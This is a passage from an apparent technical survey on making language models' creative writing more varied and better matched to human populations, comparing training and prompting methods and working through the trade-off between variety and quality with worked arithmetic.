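Whether this is a failure depends on the target. A model meant to match what fans write is missing a large part of the range. Staying near the centre is more defensible if the model is meant to match what fans like to read, because Jing and colleagues found that familiar stories earned the most kudos. But a model that always stays near the centre will never write an unusual success like "I am Groot".

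Part of the fan-fiction gap probably comes from how the comparison was set up. The people were posting to a community of fans, while the models answered a plain request for a Harry Potter story of the right length. The held-out stories also came from the same website as the reference stories, which gave them an advantage over the models. These problems affect the other two tasks less, because people and models received similar instructions. The gap was even larger in those tasks.

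The measure is also approximate, because embeddings capture general meaning better than voice or structure. Two people and two language models checked 600 pairs of responses without knowing which were close. For the rope, they judged 77% of the covered human responses clearly similar to the nearest model response, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, only 32% of the covered stories clearly shared an event with the nearest model story, and 43% clearly shared a style, so a covered story may still contain much that no model wrote. The absolute scores changed with the embedding model and the radius, but average model coverage stayed below the human level in every variation.

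All five models were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models had no consistent advantage. The size of the gap may be quite different for today's leading assistants.

Coverage also doesn't test distributional pluralism in the strict sense, because it ignores how often the model gives each response. Low coverage is good evidence that a model doesn't match a population, but a model can have high coverage and still not match it. The model that chooses the storm 90% of the time has about a 99% chance of producing all three images at least once in 100 attempts. If poems with the same image count as neighbours, it would then cover every human poem, but the divergence would still be 0.21 bits and nine users in ten would still get the storm.

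### Describing a population and sampling from it

A model may produce outputs at the wrong frequencies even when it can report the right ones. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a toss. The models' probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 tosses in a row or output the percentages directly.

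Meister and colleagues then asked models to reproduce how various groups had answered survey questions. They measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|.

For the three sea images, this is ½(0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so half of the model's choices would have to change.

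| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | .226 | .325 | not given |
| GPT-4 | .229 | .278 | .550 |
| Llama 3 70B | .244 | .328 | .495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .291 | .318 | .455 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have scored .363, better than any of the token probabilities in the table. The gap between the first two columns is partly noise, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would still have had an average error of .115. Token probabilities have no such sampling error, and they matter most for an assistant in ordinary use, where each user gets a separate draw.

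Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the distribution and a separate program make the random draw. For a poem, the model might list possible images with percentages, the program would pick one, and the model would write about it. The percentages would still have to be accurate, and the best models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were only modestly better than people at guessing other people's answers. The model would also have to generate the images itself, whereas survey questions come with answer options.

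For one of their datasets, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, based on short summaries. Steering models towards a group's answers worked less well for books than for political opinions. When told to answer as Democrats, models on average gave "very unlikely to read" a probability of 13%, while real Democrats chose it 33% of the time. The models also gave "very likely to read" a probability of 25%, compared with a real share of 12%. Showing the models a group's real answers to five similar questions reduced the error considerably. A developer who wants to match readers would therefore do better to collect some real preferences than to rely on a demographic label.

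### Clichés in proportion

A model that perfectly matched a population would also reproduce its bad writing. Sorensen and colleagues object to repeating common answers even when they are harmful, and the same objection applies to clichés and clumsy lines in creative work. If a quarter of a population would write a bad poem, a calibrated model gives a bad poem to a quarter of its users, and few people who ask an assistant for a poem want that risk.

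With the filter that Sorensen and colleagues suggest, the model discards everything outside the window of acceptable responses W and scales up the rest:

P<sub>W</sub>(y) = P(y) / Σ<sub>w∈W</sub> P(w), for y in W.

Limiting the model to a window of acceptable writing excludes bad work but makes clichés more common. Suppose that out of 100 poems people would write about the sea, 25 are too poor to accept, 40 are competent but clichéd, and 35 are competent and less predictable. Once the model drops the first 25, the clichéd poems rise from 40% of the total to 40/75, or 53%. A stricter window could exclude them as well, but many readers find them acceptable, so the developer would be imposing a taste on the population instead of matching it.

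Another reply is to choose a more skilled population. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers favoured fine-tuned models' imitations of acclaimed authors, which suggests that this can work. A detection program recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. However, each fine-tuned model imitated a single author. A default for everyone would have to draw on many authors in some proportion, and somebody would have to choose them.

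That choice is easier to defend to experts than to the public. The trained readers in that study agreed moderately about the quality of the prompted excerpts (a kappa of 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed (0.08). Experts can therefore give a model a fairly definite target for "good writing", but most users may not enjoy the result, as the ratings of ChatGPT's poems suggest. A model matched to skilled writers also reproduces their habits. If a third of published poets would use the same image, the model would use it a third of the time.

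The remaining objection to matching is that each user sees only one response. Suppose 60% of readers prefer sad poems and 40% prefer funny ones, and the model can't tell which kind of reader is asking. If it always writes a sad poem, it satisfies 60% of them. If it writes sad poems 60% of the time and funny ones 40% of the time, it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching therefore satisfies slightly fewer readers on average, but it spreads the disappointment across both groups, since readers who prefer funny poems get one 40% of the time instead of never.

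## Training and prompting methods, and their cost in quality

Once a developer has chosen a target, they can pursue it by training the model differently, rewording the prompt, or combining several models. Any of these can make individual responses worse, but some methods reduce quality far more than others, and part of the apparent loss depends on how researchers measure quality.

### Training on many outputs from one source

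Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues published in 2025, is an attempt to serve all three targets with one model. It takes the place of ordinary post-training. The developer starts from a base model and trains it on most of Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks drawn from more than 40 data sources, leaving the other tasks for testing. One training task might contain a single person's film ratings, while others contain haiku, baby names or tosses of a biased coin. Most have no single correct output. The developer builds and uses each training example as follows:

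1. Write a short description of the task, such as "English haiku". In one case out of five, leave it out.
2. Add several outputs from the same source in random order, each followed by an end marker. If the outputs answer questions, as in a survey, put each question before its answer.
3. Have the model predict the sequence, but count only the outputs toward the loss. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because the model has too little to go on.
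4. Go through the data only once.

For a description z and outputs y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub>, the loss is

L = −Σ<sub>j</sub> log p(y<sub>j</sub> | z, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>j−1</sub>).

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, and any haiku in the collection could come next. As with base models, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source. A model that put nearly all its probability on one haiku would receive a large penalty whenever a different one appeared, so training on the first output encourages the model to spread its probability across the collection.

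Earlier outputs give a model evidence about their source, so it can lower its loss on later outputs by steering its predictions toward that source. Suppose the source is one of two equally likely poets, and 90% of one poet's poems are bleak, compared with 10% of the other's. Before the model sees any poems, the best estimate of the chance that the next one is bleak is 50%. After one bleak poem, the probability that the source is the bleaker poet rises to 90%, so the estimate for the next poem becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a second bleak poem, it rises to 89%. A model has to update in roughly this way to keep its loss low.

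Shuffling the outputs keeps the model from relying on their position, and a single pass through the data gives it little chance to memorise individual haiku. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a request for a random country in Asia. An instruction-tuned model often names the same country every time, and a base model tends to favour countries that its training text mentions more often. Training on shuffled lists pushes the model toward naming every country equally often.

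They also checked the explanation by changing which outputs the model was trained on. Their main measure was yield, the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts. With the full method, the average yield was 36.7 when the prompt contained only a description and 42.1 when it contained only three examples. Training on the first output alone left the yield from descriptions almost unchanged (37.9) but reduced the yield from examples to 33.0. Training on the last output alone reduced the two yields to 17.1 and 35.4. The first output therefore seems to teach the model to produce a range of outputs from a description, and the later ones help it use examples.

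### Steering, yield and fit

Sorensen and colleagues tested how ordinary post-training affects steering by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a description and some examples from one source, such as a person's earlier survey answers, and predicted the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven improvements involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-tuned models are trained for.

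The tuned models were worse at using examples when the examples had to override their default behavior, as they would if someone pasted in five of their own poems and asked for a sixth. Tuning did not make the models worse at using examples in general. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, in the same format, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the base model's ability to be steered and seldom improved it. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, it raised accuracy over the base model in 3 of 15 comparisons, lowered it in 2 and made no significant difference in 10. These tasks covered subjects such as values and flight preferences, and none asked for a poem or a story, so there is no direct evidence yet that the method helps a model imitate a writer.

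The gains in coverage were much larger. For 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, each model made 100 attempts from a description alone.

| Model | Yield, Spectrum Tuning | Yield, better of base and instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 24.0 |

More than 70% of the instruction-tuned models' outputs were valid, but for Gemma and Qwen only about 5% of the valid ones were distinct. The base models' outputs varied more, but fewer than 20% were valid. With Spectrum Tuning, more than 60% of outputs were valid, and about half of the valid ones were distinct.

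Base models need examples to do the task, but with them they nearly match Spectrum Tuning. Given a description and three examples, the base models had an average yield of 44.2, compared with 49.2 for Spectrum Tuning and 20.7 for instruction tuning. So Spectrum Tuning's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to supply examples. Yield also treats any two different strings as distinct, which works for names of countries but would count two wordings of the same river metaphor as two ideas.

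For distributional pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with known frequencies in seven further datasets. Spectrum Tuning came closer to those frequencies than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied with it in 10 and did worse in 1. On one dataset, Meister and colleagues' survey of which books people would read, Gemma's divergence from the respondents was 0.051 bits after Spectrum Tuning, 0.063 for the base model and 0.328 after instruction tuning. Most of the benefit over instruction tuning thus comes from avoiding the divergence that instruction tuning adds.

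### Human judgments and general performance

Programs can't check the responses to most creative requests, so Sorensen and colleagues also had people judge four Gemma responses to each of 200 open-ended prompts. Half the prompts came from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, and half from Infinity-Chat. A response counted as valid if three of four annotators accepted it, and a separate model identified duplicates.

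On the NoveltyBench prompts, Spectrum Tuning had a significantly higher yield than either the base model or the instruction-tuned model. On Infinity-Chat, it did no better than the base model, though both beat the instruction-tuned one. Sorensen and colleagues note that many Infinity-Chat prompts set precise requirements, such as an answer in five words, which their model often missed. Creative requests often include such requirements, and a varied set of poems is little use to someone who needed four lines if half of the poems have six.

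The same weakness appears on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following.

| Model | Base | Spectrum Tuning | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 41% | 81% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73% | 71% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 38% | 79% |

On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the base Gemma model scored 6.9, compared with 5.9 after Spectrum Tuning and 53.8 after instruction tuning. Spectrum Tuning therefore did little harm to the base model, but it lacks most of the benefit of instruction tuning because it doesn't train on instructions and chats in the usual way. It is unclear whether one model can offer both good chat responses and variety, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need a separate model for each. They also warn that their model tries to follow any description, including a harmful one, so a public assistant would need further safeguards.

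### Asking for several answers

Most people can't retrain a model, but they can ask it for a list of answers. In Liu and colleagues' study of 18 open models, requesting all the answers in one prompt produced more diverse sets than requesting one or two at a time. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write several stories in one context, with an instruction to vary them. These stories differed more in features such as characters, settings and genres than stories the models wrote separately, but less than the base models' stories. Asking for a list serves Overton pluralism as long as the user sees the whole list.

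In verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the model lists several candidates and states a probability for each. It might propose the river with a probability of 0.5, the thief with 0.3 and the weaver with 0.2, and a program could then draw one of them at random.

The case for the method begins with how people judge text during post-training. In a summary of this research, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, describe a typicality bias: people tend to prefer responses that a base model finds likelier, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on these preferences typically aims for

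p(y) ∝ p<sub>base</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If the responses are otherwise equally good and typicality adds α log p<sub>base</sub>(y) to the reward, this becomes

p(y) ∝ p<sub>base</sub>(y)<sup>1 + α/β</sup>.

With α/β = 3, a base model that writes about the river 50% of the time, the thief 30% and the weaver 20% shifts to 87%, 11% and 2%, for reasons unrelated to quality. Asking for a list of five metaphors partly avoids this, because even the most typical list contains five different ones.

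A stated probability can serve distributional pluralism only if the prompt names a population and the model estimates that population's habits well. Otherwise, verbalized sampling mainly gives users a wider choice. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) point out that the method is also limited by using the same prompt every time, so users' lists differ only through random sampling.

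A user who dislikes the first answer can also ask for another in the same conversation. The model then has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do when the user presses "regenerate". Over several turns the user sees more of the Overton window, but this doesn't help users who stop after the first poem.

### Rewording the request

Adding "creative" to a prompt is easier still. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on the same 12 topics and 15 models. In separate versions, they asked the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, or to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective version, by their embedding measures, cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery.

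The effective rank of the embeddings measures variety as roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses differ. The poet prompt raised the effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across the pooled responses. Longer answers can't explain the increase, since this prompt produced the shortest responses.

The number of ideas hardly changed. When a language model labelled the main idea of each response, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses with a clear label, but the share of responses without a clear label rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Some of those responses may contain new ideas that the labels didn't fit, and others may just be obscure.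 Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether readers liked the results.

Asking a model to be original seems to change its wording more reliably than its ideas. It also isn't steerable pluralism in any useful sense, because a word like "startling" gives the model little information about what the particular user likes.

### Telling the model what to vary

A more specific prompt can name the ways that matter in which responses should differ. Zhang and colleagues have the model first write a set of outlines, each with four to six keywords for features such as tone, perspective and focus, and then write one response from each outline. In another version, the model lists dimensions and possible values, and a program selects combinations that differ in as many dimensions as possible. For example, one story might be satirical and told by a child, and another earnest and told by a ghost.

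Varied outlines help only if the differences survive into the finished text. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a transmission score,

T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X),

where X is the prompt, Z the outline and Y the response. The denominator is the variety of the outlines, and the numerator is how much the response reveals about which outline produced it. With four equally likely outlines, the outlines contain 2 bits of variety. If a reader can tell only whether a story came from the first pair or the second, 1 bit survives and T is 0.5. Across five kinds of task, including stories and poems, and four models, writing from outlines produced more variety than plain repetition or verbalized sampling, at comparable quality.

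Some requests shouldn't produce variety. A model told to give five different answers to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" will have to make some up. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a two-step method. The model first sorts the request into one of eight categories, such as factual questions, problem-solving and creative writing, then receives a prompt that defines a meaningful difference for that category. For a maths problem, that means reaching the same answer in a different way, and for creative writing it means changing the tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure.

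Jain and colleagues asked models for five responses. On questions with only one correct answer, general requests for diversity produced about two different answers. With task-dependent prompts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave a single answer. On open-ended requests, the task-dependent prompts produced more distinct responses than the general ones.

Language models did the counting, using the same definitions as the prompts. A model told to change the genre could therefore score well with a judge told to look for changes of genre, even if readers saw little difference. To check this, Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people, who each marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Half the people saw the definitions, and the rest used their own sense of what mattered. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, and each of the three judge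 models correlated at 0.90 or higher with the group without definitions.

That is reassuring overall, but less so for creative writing. On the 15 creative-writing pairs, the judges' correlations with people were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, while a plain embedding comparison reached 0.79. People also agreed with one another least in this category. The study gives stronger evidence that task-dependent prompts avoid pointless variety in factual answers than that they produce better sets of poems.

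Outlines and task-dependent prompts both serve Overton pluralism. They could also serve steerable pluralism if the user's preferences fixed some dimensions, so that, for example, every poem was bleak but the images and forms varied.

### Choosing or mixing models

Since models have different strengths, a system can try to pick the best one for each query. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a router, to predict from the query which of their 18 models would produce the best set of 50 answers. The router raised diversity coverage, their combined measure of quality and distinctness, from 23.8% with the best single model to 26.3%. This was about a quarter of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved.

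The gain carried over only partly to a second set of prompts. The router that did best on the first set scored 39.3% on the second, not significantly above the single model's 38.6%, though another version reached 40.7%. A router also requires keeping 18 models running. It serves Overton pluralism, and its training doesn't refer to any particular user or population.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) combines a base model and its post-trained version within a single response. A router repeatedly selects which model supplies the next tokens. If the base model supplied the word after "Time is a" and the post-trained model finished the sentence, the result could be an unusual image in a well-formed line. Changing the router's threshold shifts the balance between variety and quality. Together, the models achieved better combinations of variety and quality than adjusting the settings of either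 model alone could achieve.

This method could increase variety across users, since each person's response can take a different direction from the start. But the responses inherit the base model's preferences, so they would match a chosen population only by luck. The method also needs access to the base model, which companies often restrict, as Sorensen and colleagues point out.

### Keeping the subjects of the base model

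Springer and colleagues treat the loss of variety as a side effect of instruction-tuning examples, which teach the model both how to respond and which subjects to choose. If most of the stories in the data are about a kind girl in a village, the model learns to write about her as well as to write clearly.

The evidence comes partly from comparing Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models produced more varied stories, but with ordinary prompting, larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied ones. More instruction data also reduced variety in smaller models trained for the study. One possible reason is that a larger model, or one trained on more examples, fits the narrow instruction data more closely.

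Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of subject from the writing. If x is the request, z a set of tags and y the response, the aim is

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> R(z | x) Q(y | x, z).

R is the spread of subjects learned from the pretraining text, and Q is the way of responding learned from the instruction data. During pretraining, a language model adds tags before each passage for features such as topic, location and characters. The instruction tuning examples also include tags, but these don't count toward the loss, so the model being trained gets no direct training to choose the instruction data's subjects. When someone asks for a story, it first writes tags, perhaps with Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story that fits them.

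In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Variety, measured as average entropy over eight story features, was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 with the new method. When the model skipped the tags and wrote the story directly, the score fell to 7.01. Adding tags only during instruction tuning didn't work well, so a developer would have to use the method from the start of training. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a model the size of a leading assistant.

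The method moves a model toward distributional pluralism, but its reference population is the people who wrote the pretraining text, and they are not an obvious choice for bedtime stories.

### Fine-tuning on the population itself

A developer who wants to match a specific group can fine-tune on that group's responses. Skobelev and colleagues examined whether this makes a model as varied as the group. They measure variety by the chance that two independent responses coincide,

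C(p) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>,

and divide the model's figure by the population's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse. A ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning that the model varies more than people do. In the earlier example of sea poems, people chose a storm, a grave and a mirror 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, so two of them would coincide with a probability of 0.34. For the model, at 90%, 5% and 5%, the probability was 0.815. The ratio is 2.4.

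They also prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where p is the population, q is the model, and KL is how far the model's average cross-entropy loss on the population's responses exceeds the lowest possible. A model that predicts a group's responses almost perfectly therefore can't be much more repetitive than the group. The bound is loose: for the sea poems the difference is 0.475 and the limit is 0.87.

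Four small models were fine-tuned on three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. The model that started closest to 1 got worse at first, reaching 2.22 on one survey, so fine-tuning on a small dataset can be worse than not fine-tuning. On solutions to programming problems, two models started out more varied than people and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all of them toward the human level.

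In one experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories about 5, 14 or 48 topics, and found that an ordinary model's output was more varied when its training data was more varied. Fine-tuning makes a model's output more like its training data, so broad data should widen the model's range and narrow data should reduce it.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model matches the group. If the model wrote about a mirror 40% of the time and about the storm and the grave 30% each, its ratio would also be 1, even though its favourite would be wrong. Skobelev and colleagues tested surveys and code, not creative writing. For a general assistant, the missing data would be thousands of responses from real people to ordinary creative requests.

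### Whether variety costs quality

Researchers often describe a trade-off between diversity and quality, but the evidence for it differs depending on whether "quality" means that a response is valid, that it follows the user's instructions, or that a judge rates it highly.

Increasing variety need not reduce validity much. In tests of Spectrum Tuning, a somewhat smaller share of outputs was valid than with instruction tuning, but the yield, meaning the number of distinct valid outputs, was several times higher for two of the three models. The instruction-tuned model would therefore be better for someone who wants a single usable name, but not for someone who wants thirty.

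Instruction following suffered far more, with Spectrum-tuned Gemma scoring about half as high as the instruction-tuned version. The base model scored only slightly higher than the Spectrum-tuned one, so the gap seems to come from leaving out ordinary instruction tuning, which other methods keep. The annotation-anchored models of Springer and colleagues stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary models on average across nine reasoning and knowledge tests. At the largest size, they scored 36.4% on school mathematics, compared with 35.4% for the ordinary model. Those tests show that variety didn't make the models less capable, but they don't measure how closely a poem follows a brief.

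Researchers disagree about whether making responses more diverse lowers their judged quality. Jain and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off may come from poor measures. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, more diverse GPT-4o responses scored much worse. When they counted meaningful differences and had language models grade each response against a checklist written for its prompt, the drop in quality was negligible.

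Their criticism of general reward models is plausible, especially for creative work. If people's preferences favour typical text, a reward model trained on them will probably score an unusual poem lower for being unusual. But the checklist has only five grades, with 4 for good and 5 for very good, so it can fail to distinguish a fine poem from an adequate one. It also rewards a response for including what the prompt called for, which is closer to validity than to literary merit. The result averages over seven categories, including maths problems, so it doesn't isolate creative writing. The trade-off was more noticeable for the open-weight models, perhaps partly because they sorted only about half of the requests correctly, compared with 85% for the commercial ones.

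Other results do show a loss of quality. When Springer and colleagues raised the temperature of ordinary instruction-tuned models, the judged quality of their stories fell, and beyond a certain point the stories didn't become more varied. The annotation-anchored models wrote much more varied stories at the same quality. Liu and colleagues' results also show a trade-off between variety and quality across models, with quality scored by a reward model.

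| Model used for each query | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Random model | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Router's choice | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Best choice, made afterwards | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The best single model gave many distinct answers of below-average quality. The router kept most of that variety and nearly matched the random model's quality. So there is a trade-off between variety and quality for a fixed model or a fixed temperature, but a better method can reduce it. The last row overstates how much, because its winners were selected by the same scores it reports.

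Whenever a judge has a favourite, varying the answers lowers the average rating. Suppose a judge gives the river metaphor 8 out of 10, the thief 7.5 and the candle 7. A model that always writes about the river averages 8, and one that uses all three equally averages 7.5. On a coarser scale where all three were rated "good", there would be no measured loss. This could explain much of the disagreement between Jain and colleagues and those who report a trade-off, because a real loss can be too small to show up on a checklist.

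Whether half a point matters depends on how well the judge represents readers. In the human evaluation of Spectrum Tuning, two annotators who compared the same sets of responses agreed on about three quarters of validity judgments. They agreed only 42% of the time on which set was better overall or whether the two were about the same, not far above the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three options.

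## What each target gives one reader, a returning reader and the public

The example of sad and funny poems showed that if each reader sees only one poem, matching the distribution of preferences in a population satisfies fewer readers than always writing the favourite. The comparison changes if readers can choose from a list, describe what they want or ask again. Suppose many people ask for a poem about the sea, and 60% of them want version A, 30% want version B and 10% want version C. Each reader is satisfied only by the version they want, which is worth 1 to them.

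### One request

A model that always writes A satisfies 60% of readers. A model that draws one version at the population's frequencies satisfies A readers 60% of the time, B readers 30% and C readers 10%, which comes to

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

A list of all three poems satisfies everyone, but gives each reader two more to read. Let c be the fraction of the right poem's value that a reader loses by reading one extra poem. For steering, let a be the share of readers whose taste the model identifies correctly, and k the fraction of that value lost by answering the model's question.

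| What the model does | Average value per reader |
|---|---|
| Always writes A | 0.60 |
| Draws one version at the population's frequencies | 0.46 |
| Lists A and B | 0.90 − c |
| Lists A, B and C | 1 − 2c |
| Asks, then writes one poem | a − k |

Adding B to the list satisfies another 30% of readers but lowers the value for every reader by c, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.30. Adding C satisfies only another 10%, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.10. The full list is best at c = 0.05, with a value of 0.90, and the list of two is best at c = 0.20, with a value of 0.70.

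These thresholds assume that people read the whole list. If they instead read in the order A, B, C and stop at the poem they want, A readers read nothing extra, B readers read one extra poem and C readers read two, an average of 0.5. The full list is then worth 1 − 0.5c, and including C is worthwhile for any c below 1, because only the people who want it read that far. A good order therefore avoids most of the extra reading in a long list, at least for readers who know what they want when they see it. Someone who needs to compare all three still loses 2c.

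If the model identifies readers' tastes correctly 80% of the time and asking a question subtracts 0.05, asking is worth 0.75. That is better than always writing A and, for people who read everything, better than either list if c is above 0.15. Having only three versions favours lists. With a hundred equally popular versions, a list of three would satisfy 3% of readers, while a model that asked and then identified the right version 80% of the time would still satisfy 80%.

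### A reader who asks again

Some readers press "regenerate" until they get what they want. If each attempt is independent and produces a version with probability q, a reader who wants that version needs 1/q attempts on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. With p<sub>i</sub> as the share of readers who want version i, the average over all readers is

E = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>.

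If the model matches the population, every q<sub>i</sub> equals p<sub>i</sub>, each of the three terms is 1, and E is 3. If the model produces all three versions equally often, every reader needs three attempts on average, so E is again 3. E is the same for both methods whatever the shares, but matching the population makes readers who want a less common version wait longer, while producing the versions equally often gives every reader the same average wait.

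To find the best probabilities, consider moving a little probability from one version to another. At the minimum this can't help, which requires p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>² to be the same for every version. Each q<sub>i</sub> must then be proportional to the square root of p<sub>i</sub>, and

E = (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)² ≈ 2.68.

Press derived this rule for security screening, in a paper whose abstract appears in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010). Screening people in proportion to how likely they are to be a threat is no more efficient than screening at random, because officers keep rechecking the same innocent people. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* illustrates the same problem with a cook who has no memory and is searching a cookbook for one recipe. When a reader presses "regenerate", the model likewise tries again for the response the reader wants,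 with no memory of its earlier attempts.

| How the model chooses | A readers | B readers | C readers | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (60%, 30%, 10%) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Uniform | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Square root (47%, 33%, 19%) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.68 |
| Mostly A (90%, 8%, 2%) | 1.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 9.4 |
| A, B, C in order, no repeats | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Avoiding repeats helps far more than adjusting the probabilities. If three different versions came in random order, a user would need only two attempts on average to get the one they wanted. They can get much of this benefit by asking for another poem in the same conversation.

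The fourth row resembles the concentrated models that researchers have measured. Such a model satisfies about 57% of readers on the first attempt, compared with 46% for the matched model. Concentration therefore does almost no harm to people who ask once, but it greatly harms those who want B or C and keep asking.

Real readers also give up. If everyone stops after three attempts, matching satisfies 79% of readers, the square-root rule 77% and uniform sampling 70%, so the square-root rule is best only if readers have unlimited patience. Showing A, B and C in order still satisfies everyone. A little evidence exists on how long people continue, though it comes from writers looking for ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let 98 people request up to five story ideas from GPT-4. These people made 2.55 requests on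 average, and about a quarter requested all five ideas.

### What the public ends up with

If all readers choose freely from a list of three, 60% keep A, 30% keep B and 10% keep C. Perfectly accurate steering produces the same mix, and so does matching. Its effective number is

exp(−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 2.45,

compared with 1 if everyone gets A. But under matching, 54% of readers have a poem they didn't want. Lists and steering thus achieve the aim of distributional pluralism, as far as the poems people keep are concerned, without giving anyone a poem at random.

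This depends on readers choosing. Suppose half of them take the first poem on the list without reading further. If A always comes first, the mix becomes 80% A, 15% B and 5% C, and the effective number falls to 1.85, although 80% of readers are still satisfied. If the model instead draws the first poem at the population's frequencies, the mix returns to 60/30/10, but satisfaction falls to 73%. Matching may therefore be more useful for deciding which poem to list first than for choosing the only poem a person gets.

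Errors in steering can have the same effect. A model might misread 20% of readers. If each version gains as many readers through these errors as it loses, the mix stays at 60/30/10. If every error gives A to someone who wanted B or C, the mix is 80/15/5 again. The second pattern seems more likely, because a model that knows little about someone will tend to rely on what most people want.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) builds this tendency into a mathematical model. Preferences lie along a line, with most people near the middle. Describing a preference to the AI takes effort, and the AI combines an imprecise description with its prior expectation of what people want. For example, if a reader wants a bleakness of 9 out of 10, the average is 5, and the AI gives the two equal weight, the poem will have a bleakness of 7. Everyone's result moves toward the middle, and people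 with unusual tastes lose the most. In the model, easier communication with the AI increases diversity, and content from people with the most distinctive preferences does much to limit sameness. The model reduces a whole range of tastes to a single number, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Lists with the same gaps

A list can offer a real choice and still leave out what some people want. If a random 10% of lists omit the reader's version, a second request will usually produce it. If every list omits C, 90% of readers are still satisfied, but those who want C will never get it, however often they ask. If they settle for A, the public ends up with 70% A and 30% B, an effective number of 1.84 versions.

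Experiments on writing with AI suggest that shared gaps of this kind matter. In Doshi and Hauser's study, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story, either without AI or with the option to request one AI idea or up to five. Independent readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea available and 0.72 with five. These increases are about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories, so the effect was modest, but offering more ideas hardly reduced it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the help while the stories as a group become less varied.

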